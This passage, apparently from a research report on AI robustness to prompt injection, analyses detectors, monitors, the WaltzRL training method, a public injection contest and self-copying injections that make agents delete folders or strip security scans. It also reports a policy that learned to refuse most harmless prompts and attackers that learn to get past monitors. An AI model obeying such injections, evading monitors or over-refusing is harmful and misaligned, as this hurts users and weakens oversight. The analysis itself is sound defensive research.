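At this rate of attack, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,500 for half the alarms to be real, and none of the detectors above comes close to that. If all of GuardAdvisor's errors on harmless prompts were false alarms, about one in 570 of its alarms would be real.

Whether this makes the detector useless depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system blocks the prompt, it wrongly refuses about 10,000 people per million prompts. If it only sends the prompt to a slower and more accurate check, false alarms do little harm.

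Records also become more useful as they accumulate. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that each of the attacker's prompts has a 95 per cent chance of raising an alarm. After one alarm, the account is still 99 per cent likely to be harmless. After three alarms from three prompts, it would be 99 per cent likely to be an attacker's if false alarms were independent. The real probability is lower, because a harmless user who sets off the detector once, such as a toxicologist, will probably set it off again. Even so, a policy that silently resists attacks gives the operator no such records, and an attacker can keep trying from the same account.

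### A detector as the source of reward

One way to turn detection into better answers is to train the policy on the detector's labels. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the training of both the detector and the policy. The detector, Qwen3Guard, learned to label prompts and responses by supervised fine-tuning on 1.19 million examples. Besides "safe" and "unsafe" it has a third label, "controversial", which an operator can count as either, giving a coarse threshold. With controversial prompts counted as unsafe, the 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 91.4 per cent on the Aegis benchmark and 68.8 per cent on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. With them counted as safe, it scored 76.0 and 81.3 per cent. The benchmarks differ in what they count as unsafe, so neither setting suits both.

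The researchers then used the 4-billion-parameter detector to train Qwen3-4B, a policy of the same size, on attacks from WildJailbreak. They tried two rewards. The simpler one gave 1 if the detector judged both the policy's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The other combined the detector with a helpfulness score $h$ from a separate reward model:

$$r=\begin{cases}\min(-10,\,h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\,h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal}\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

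Under this reward, a refusal scores higher than an unsafe answer but usually lower than a safe and useful one, even when the request is harmful. The table gives results, as percentages, for the policy without written reasoning. Two models other than the detector judged safety, because the detector had been used to train the policy.

| Reward | Safe, per WildGuard | Safe, per Qwen3-235B | Refusals | Arena-Hard wins |
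|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Detector only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| Detector and helpfulness | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 | 10.7 |

With the detector alone as reward, the policy learned to refuse nearly everything. Refusing is correct for many of the test prompts, since 2,000 of the 2,210 are harmful. But if the refusal rate covers the whole test, the policy must have refused at least 64 per cent of the harmless ones. With the combined reward, the policy stopped refusing nearly everything and gave safe answers to most harmful requests. The results were similar with written reasoning, though the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 55.9 to 51.2 per cent under the combined reward.

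So better detection can lead to better answers when a developer deliberately trains for it. The policy also learns the detector's mistakes, as with any learned judge. Of the two outside judges, WildGuard rated 1.9 per cent of the final policy's answers unsafe, and the much larger Qwen3-235B rated 13.5 per cent unsafe. Qwen3-235B also rated more answers unsafe before training, so the gap isn't all due to reward hacking. The policy improved greatly by either measure.

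A detector used as the reward becomes a worse monitor of the policy it trained, because the harm it misses tends to become a larger share of the harm that remains, as Lee and colleagues found with Jev. A developer who wants both a reward and a monitor should therefore keep a separate detector out of training for monitoring.

Both of these rewards apply to the policy's written reasoning, which carries a similar risk. The policy may learn to write innocuous reasoning before harmful answers that the detector misses, which would leave less evidence for a monitor that reads the reasoning.

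### Advice instead of a block

A detector that blocks a response discards everything useful in it, and a detector can't fix a needless refusal. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces blocking with advice. Its method, WaltzRL, trains two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to work together.

1. The conversation agent answers the user's prompt.
2. The feedback agent reads the prompt and the answer, reasons privately, and labels whether the answer is unsafe and whether it is an over-refusal.
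3. If either label is positive, the feedback agent's written advice goes to the conversation agent, which revises its answer. Otherwise the first answer stands.

The conversation agent gets a reward of 1 for an answer that is neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, and 0 for any other. The feedback agent's main reward is the conversation agent's reward after the advice minus its reward before, so it gets 1 for turning a bad answer into a good one and −1 for spoiling a good answer. This reward counts only if both of the feedback agent's labels were right. Without that condition, the accuracy of its labels fell during training. In the first stage, the conversation agent stays frozen and the feedback agent also gets a separate reward for correct labels. In the second stage, both agents learn.

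The table compares this with ordinary reinforcement learning on one model and with a detector, Llama Guard 4, that turns unsafe responses into refusals. The attack success rates are averages over three fixed sets of attacks, and the over-refusal rates over two sets of harmless requests.

| System | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| With Llama Guard 4 | 9.0 | 29.8 |
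| Trained alone by reinforcement learning | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| Trained alone, with Llama Guard 4 | 5.3 | 14.9 |
| Two untrained agents | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| WaltzRL | 3.7 | 7.6 |

The third and fourth rows isolate the effect of adding a detector to a policy that already answers well. The detector more than halved the successful attacks but nearly doubled the over-refusals. WaltzRL did better on both measures. However, the attacks used to test it were fixed in advance, so the comparison does not show how its two agents would perform against an attacker who targets both.

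Zhang and colleagues also tested whether perfect detection would be enough. They used the correct labels to choose a stock sentence telling the untrained conversation agent to avoid unsafe content or to stop refusing. The attack success rate was 7.0 per cent and the over-refusal rate was 16.6 per cent. With a trained feedback agent advising a frozen conversation agent, the rates were lower, at 5.1 and 14.2 per cent, although the feedback agent's labels were often wrong. The content of the advice evidently matters, perhaps because a model is less likely to reverse a refusal without being given a reason.

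The second stage of training gives perhaps the clearest sign that answers can improve without better detection. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 11.7 to 4.6 per cent, and over-refusal on the harmless requests of OR-Bench fell from 35.1 to 9.9 per cent. The accuracy of the feedback agent's labels changed little, going from 71.4 to 70.1 per cent on WildJailbreak and from 58.3 to 60.6 per cent on OR-Bench. The comparison is imperfect because the conversation agent's answers, which the feedback agent labels, also changed during training. A detector with 60 or 70 per cent accuracy would be unacceptable for blocking answers, but it can be used to advise the conversation agent because a false alarm leads only to a second draft. On general requests from AlpacaEval, the feedback agent triggered a second draft 6.7 per cent of the time.

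If GuardAdvisor finds a concern, the application puts GuardAdvisor's explanation in front of the user's prompt, and the policy answers both together. A judge preferred GPT-4o-mini's answers with this advice to those without it 63 per cent of the time on prompts with typing errors and similar noise, and 69 per cent of the time on prompts that test honesty about the model's own limits. Both kinds of prompt are harmless, so these comparisons do not measure resistance to attacks.

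A prompt rewriter replaces the user's text before the policy reads it. Developers can train the rewriter with reinforcement learning, using the quality of the policy's answer as the reward, which is useful when they can't change the policy's weights. However, this doesn't make the policy itself more robust, and the operator isn't alerted to an attack unless the rewriter also labels the prompt. A rewriter that removes too much will also change what an honest user asked for.

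### A monitor on top of a trained defender

Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same tasks by hiring 127 remote workers to attack three systems: GPT-5-Mini, a version of it trained on IH-Challenge, and the trained version with an output monitor. The monitor was the trained model, instructed to read the conversation and decide whether the response violated the order of priority among instructions. If it found a violation, the attack counted as a failure. The workers could revise their attacks as often as they liked. Those who broke a given system on a given type of task shared a bounty, usually $510, which gave them a reason to work on the hard cases and to keep their methods to themselves.

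| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Success per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Most of the improvement came from training, which cut the number of broken tasks from 98 to 31. The monitor cut it further to 19, but this second drop is less certain because chance alone would produce a gap of this size about 7 per cent of the time, even if the tasks were independent. The workers also made fewer attempts against the monitored system, but their lower success rate per attempt suggests that this doesn't fully explain the drop. The test did not measure how many good responses the monitor would have blocked.

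The monitor looked much less worthwhile against fixed attacks. Guo and colleagues tested it alongside four other additions, including repeating the higher-priority instruction after the attack and having a second model rewrite the response. Several of these helped the original GPT-5-Mini with only a small loss of general ability. For the trained model, small gains in robustness came with larger losses of ability, and some additions reduced both robustness and ability.

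This is unsurprising because training left fewer failures for a monitor to catch. The original model failed 15.9 per cent of the robustness tests and the trained one 5.9 per cent. A monitor that caught half of all failures would raise the original model's pass rate by about 8 points but the trained model's by only about 3, and its false alarms would spoil as many good answers as before. A monitor that is a copy of the defender is also likely to misread some of the same messages that the defender does.

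The monitor had a clearer effect on an attacker that learns. Guo and colleagues took a GPT-5 model without safety guardrails and trained it by reinforcement learning against the frozen defender, rewarding it whenever the Python grader detected a violation. Without the monitor, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily. With the monitor, it climbed much more slowly and stayed lower on all three families of tasks.

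A likely reason is that the monitor makes rewards scarcer. The attacker now has to find a message that makes the defender break the rule and also gets the result past the monitor. Suppose 5 per cent of its attempts make the defender break the rule and the monitor misses a fifth of those, so 1 per cent succeed. In groups of eight attempts, the share with at least one success falls from 34 to 8 per cent, and the attacker learns nothing from the other groups. A fixed list of attacks can't reveal this effect, because the attacks on it don't change in response to failure. But the monitor only slows the search. It reads the whole conversation, including the attacker's message, so an attacker with enough attempts can learn to write messages that mislead it too.

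## What robustness tests show and what they miss

The monitor that Guo and colleagues added to their trained model seemed to help very little against a fixed list of attacks, but it made a clear difference against an attacker that learned. A defence can therefore score very differently on different tests, and interpreting a score requires knowing what the test contained that the training did not. Published tests fall into four kinds.

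| Kind of test | What is new to the defender | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar attacks | Only the individual prompts | Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak, which also supplied its training requests |
| Unseen attacks | The attacker or the technique | CHASE against five attack methods absent from its training |
| Unseen domains | The kind of task | RETA on banking, after training on shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks |
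| Adaptive attackers | Attacks that change in response to this defender | 127 paid workers against GPT-5-Mini |

A test can belong to more than one row. For example, He and colleagues tested RETA against adaptive attackers in domains it was not trained on.

A test on familiar attacks mainly checks that the training worked. It can't distinguish a defender that has learned to ignore injected instructions from one that has learned to spot a single attacker's patterns. Tests on unseen attacks and domains can, but only for the attacks they include. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attackers defeated defences that had done well on static tests.

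### How far GPT-5.6's training carried over

OpenAI ran all four kinds of test on GPT-5.6. The static tests include the three sets of GPT-Red's attacks that Wallace and colleagues kept out of GPT-5.6's training: the stronger half of a ranked collection, whole datasets, and all the agentic coding attacks.

The stronger half of the tests uses harder attacks of a familiar kind. It includes one dataset from each broad domain, such as web search or function calling, so the domains were familiar to GPT-5.6 but the scenarios were new. Coding was an entirely new setting for the defense, because GPT-5.6 had learned to write code but had not trained on GPT-Red's injections there.

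GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50 to 89 per cent of the attacks in these sets, so the training carried over to stronger attacks, new scenarios and a new domain, but not fully.

Those results are not directly comparable with the better result from the test in which GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 afresh and succeeded in under 4 per cent of attempts. The held-out sets contain attacks that had already worked on some model, while the 4 per cent figure is based on every query, including GPT-Red's first rough drafts. An operator cannot use either result to determine how often an attack in ordinary traffic would succeed.

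How the researchers built the sets also helps GPT-5.6 a little. GPT-Red tailors its attacks to the model it is attacking, so an attack that broke an older model may fail on a newer one for reasons unrelated to the robustness training. But Wallace and colleagues warn that mislabelled and ambiguous cases sometimes make a score of 100 per cent impossible for any model.

GPT-Red has also had less training on attacks that use images, as well as on the jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks mentioned earlier. These gaps affect both the defender's training and its evaluation, because a weak attacker supplies fewer hard examples to train on and makes the test easier. If GPT-Red rarely succeeds with images, the defender may be strong there, or GPT-Red may be bad at image attacks. Finding out which requires testing the defender against a different attacker.

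### A public competition

Models can also be tested against human attackers. In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a three-week contest in indirect prompt injection, with help from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competing for a share of $40,000 made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

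The contest had 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent calls tools, in 15 it works on code, and in 8 it operates a computer through screenshots. Each scenario starts in the middle of a conversation, just before the agent reads outside content, and the participant writes one passage of that content. In one example, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. The participant controls the text of a marketing email and tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

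An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user showed no sign of the attack. A program checked the action, and a judge model scored the reply. The reply matters because few users read the log of every tool call.

Participants had some advantages over real attackers. They saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked for the developers' separate filters to be off, and switched off written reasoning for most of the models. They hid the models' names behind random aliases so that participants would spread their effort evenly. The main restriction was that each attack had to work in a single turn.

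Every model failed sometimes. Attacks succeeded in 8.5 per cent of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8 per cent against Kimi K2, 1.3 per cent against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0 per cent against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5. The Claude and GPT families had notably lower rates than the others, which included SecAlign-70B, a model that Meta had trained to resist injections. Tool-calling agents were the easiest to attack, at 4.8 per cent, followed by computer-using agents at 3.1 per cent and coding agents at 2.5 per cent. The coding scenarios used transcripts of real sessions, so they may have resembled the models' safety training more closely.

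General ability explains little of the difference in how easily models are attacked. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85 per cent on the science test GPQA Diamond, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often on one as on the other. Across all the models, the correlation between GPQA Diamond score and attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on the model's family and training recipe. That is plausible, but they compared finished models without varying the training, so they can't tell which part of the recipe matters.

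The attack success rates per attempt also make the best models look safer than they were. Only one attempt in 200 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, but the successful attempts covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest. At least one attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in each of the 37.

The reported success rates are also lower because an attack counts only if the model's reply conceals the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its reply passed the concealment check in about 53 per cent of those cases. For Opus 4.5 the reply passed in 24 per cent of such cases, which implies that the model took the harmful action in roughly 2 per cent of attempts, four times its headline rate. When the reply failed the check, it usually revealed something about what had happened. That is much better than concealment if the user can still undo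 the damage, but it helps little after an action such as a bank transfer.

Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks because participants knew so much. This seems too strong. Participants could test drafts without submitting them, and the rates count each test as an attempt, so they include many casual trials. Of the 67,634 attacks that participants submitted, 13 per cent succeeded. A better attacker can also exceed the bound, and GPT-Red was far more successful than the human participants when it attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios.

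### What happens when old attacks meet a new model

GPT-5.6 resisted every stored attack from this competition, but Dziemian and colleagues' replays show why this is not a prediction that it would have survived the competition.

Researchers took 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each pair of model and scenario, and ran them again on all 13 models and two others. Only 2.5 per cent worked on Claude Opus 4.5, even though the collection included 44 attacks that had worked on it the first time. People who attacked Opus 4.5 directly had succeeded in more than a third of the scenarios, so the replay alone would make it look much less vulnerable than it was.

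The difference arises because participants had aimed most of the stored attacks at other, weaker models. None of the attacks on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and 1 per cent worked on Sonnet 4.5. Attacks on strong models transfer much better to weaker ones. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. A set of attacks aimed mostly at weak models is therefore an easy test for a strong one.

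Chance also affects the results, since a stored attack did not always work again, even on the model it originally worked on. For the Claude and GPT families, such reruns succeeded 50 per cent of the time or a little more. Running each attack once on a new model can therefore miss some that would work on a second try.

The held-out attacks may also have been more familiar to GPT-5.6 than the term "held out" suggests. The most successful strategy in the contest was to imitate the model's own reasoning, which worked in 4.3 per cent of nearly 14,000 uses. GPT-Red had independently found the same strategy, and GPT-5.6's training included GPT-Red's attacks. The strategy was therefore probably not new to GPT-5.6, even though the individual prompts were. This counts in favour of the training, because an automated attacker anticipated a strategy that people used, but it also makes the replay a weaker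 test of unfamiliar strategies than it seems.

In a new competition, unlike a replay, participants can see where GPT-5.6 fails and adapt their next attack. The closest evidence comes from Gray Swan's later test, which used attacks from early 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had resisted all the older attacks in OpenAI's replay, but in this test it had an estimated 27 per cent chance of failing at least once in 15 attempts at a scenario. We can't attribute the whole difference to new attack ideas, because the newer attacks also covered coding and computer use, while OpenAI's replay used only function calls. Gray Swan's test also used a stored list of attacks, so nobody revised an attack after seeing Sol's reply.

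Fixed lists quickly lose their value as tests. Wallace and colleagues said in July 2026 that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Gray Swan responds by repeating the contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also announces a three-week public bounty for injections against agents in the software customers use, a more realistic target than a prepared conversation.

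### The arithmetic of rare failures

When a model is good enough, a test may find no failures. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes the case mentioned earlier, in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract a secret from his assistant by email, and 6,000 attempts failed. What can we rule out from such a result?

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 per cent limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

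$$(1-p)^{6000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{6000}=0.05\%$$

All 6,000 attempts failed, which is compatible with any success rate from zero to one in 2,000. With a higher rate, 6,000 attempts would have produced at least one success more than 95 per cent of the time.

One in 2,000 sounds negligible, but the chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.0005)^{1000}\approx 0.39$$

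or 39 per cent. After 10,000 attempts it would be over 99 per cent. The same rate turned up in practice when GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05 per cent of the time, as TechRepublic reported. To bring the limit down to one in a million, a tester would need about three million attempts without a success, and would need to start again with each new model.

Real attempts are not independent, which undermines both calculations. The 6,000 emails came from about 2,000 people, or about three emails each, and many of these people presumably tried the same well-known tricks. If the emails contained only 100 different ideas, each of which either works or doesn't, they count as only 100 independent attempts. The upper limit on the chance that a new idea works is then about 3 per cent, sixty times higher than if all 6,000 emails were independent. In Gray Swan's contest,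 by contrast, the average participant made 585 attempts and could see the agent's response to each, which left far more room to learn from failure.

One successful attack can also lead to many more. Dziemian and colleagues found that a single participant had written a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The chance of success per attempt was low before that person found the template and much higher afterwards, so an average over the whole contest doesn't describe either period.

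Dependence between attempts can also make the simple formula overestimate the risk. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or 324 for each of the 37 scenarios if participants had spread them evenly. If each attempt had independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of success, participants would have broken about 30 scenarios (80 per cent), but they broke 13. The successes clustered in scenarios where the model had a weakness, while in others hundreds of attempts failed. For an operator, the 39 per cent could be far too high or far too low, depending on whether the model has such a weakness in the agent's task and whether anyone persistent is looking for it.

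### What a low success rate costs the attacker

Willison warns against letting agents risk irreversible damage because 6,000 failed attacks don't guarantee that a more sophisticated one will fail. He is right about irreversible damage, but a low success rate is still valuable elsewhere because it makes attacks more expensive. An attacker with a success rate of $p$ per attempt needs $1/p$ attempts on average, which is about 12 at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the contest, 200 at Opus 4.5's, and 2,000 at a rate of 0.05 per cent. If each attempt costs ten cents in computing and effort, a success costs an average of $1.20, $20 or $200. A thief who expects to make $50 from each victim would attack the first two agents but not the third, while a spy after a company's trade secrets would pay any of these amounts.

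An attacker who needs more attempts is also easier to detect. In Irarrázaval's challenge, Google suspended an account because it was receiving so many emails, without anyone judging whether any of them were malicious. An operator that limits how many messages a stranger can send, or reviews repeated failed attacks, gains much more from a defender that fails once in 2,000 attempts than from one that fails once in 12.

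Attackers can avoid this exposure by practising privately on an open-weight model, where they can try as many attacks as they like. But attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL failed when replayed on Opus 4.5, which suggests that this works badly against the strongest models. Attackers then have to practise on the strong model itself, through an account that its developer can watch and close. This is perhaps the most useful practical effect of robustness training, and the success rate doesn't measure it. It would disappear if someone found an open-weight model that fails in the same ways as the strong one.

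### Injections that copy themselves

All these calculations treat an attack as a single event that ends when the agent obeys or refuses. But on 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a kind of injection that can spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. An agent that obeys it carries out a harmful task and also copies the injection into something other agents may read, such as an email, a file or a code comment.

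*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) summarises the cases. In the simplest, a user asks an agent to answer an email, and a hidden instruction makes the agent copy the whole original message, including the injection, into its reply. In another, a false system warning leads the agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. In a third, the agent removes a security scan from the script that builds a program. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls, and its examples show one agent reproducing the injection, not a chain of agents passing it on.

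OpenAI found this by deliberately testing for it. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report that quotes OpenAI's post at length, the researchers took the kind of goals that GPT-Red normally receives and added a requirement that the model repeat the injection where others could read it. The attacker then found ways to make it do so. An automated attacker searches for what its developers reward, so a good score against it covers only the harms that someone thought to include.

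It is not entirely clear when OpenAI found the attacks. CBINEWS says it was in June, during GPT-5.6's adversarial training, while Cross gives the date as 27 June, a day after OpenAI published GPT-5.6's system card. On either account, the discovery came too late to shape most of that training. The published failures involve models other than GPT-5.6. The email and file attacks worked on research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and an attack through a series of Slack messages worked on GPT-5.5.

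In a rough model of a self-copying injection, each compromised agent passes the injection to $k$ others, and each of those obeys with probability $q$, so one compromised agent leads to $kq$ more on average. The injection spreads when $kq$ exceeds 1 and dies out when it is below 1. At $q=3.77$ per cent, the average rate for GPT-Red's indirect injections against GPT-5.6 Sol, each compromised agent would have to pass the injection to at least 27 others for it to spread. In this model, a modest gain in robustness could stop an outbreak by bringing $kq$ below 1.

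But the average rate is probably the wrong one to use, because an injection that is already spreading has worked at least once, and many of the agents it reaches may run the same model. In Gray Swan's replays, attacks that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model succeeded against the same model again at least half the time. If $q$ is one half, an email that reaches three other agents is enough to keep the injection spreading. Whether real injections would behave like this depends on how similar the agents' tasks are and how many agents can send messages without asking their users.

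OpenAI has added self-copying to the goals it gives GPT-Red, so its later models will have met such attacks in training.
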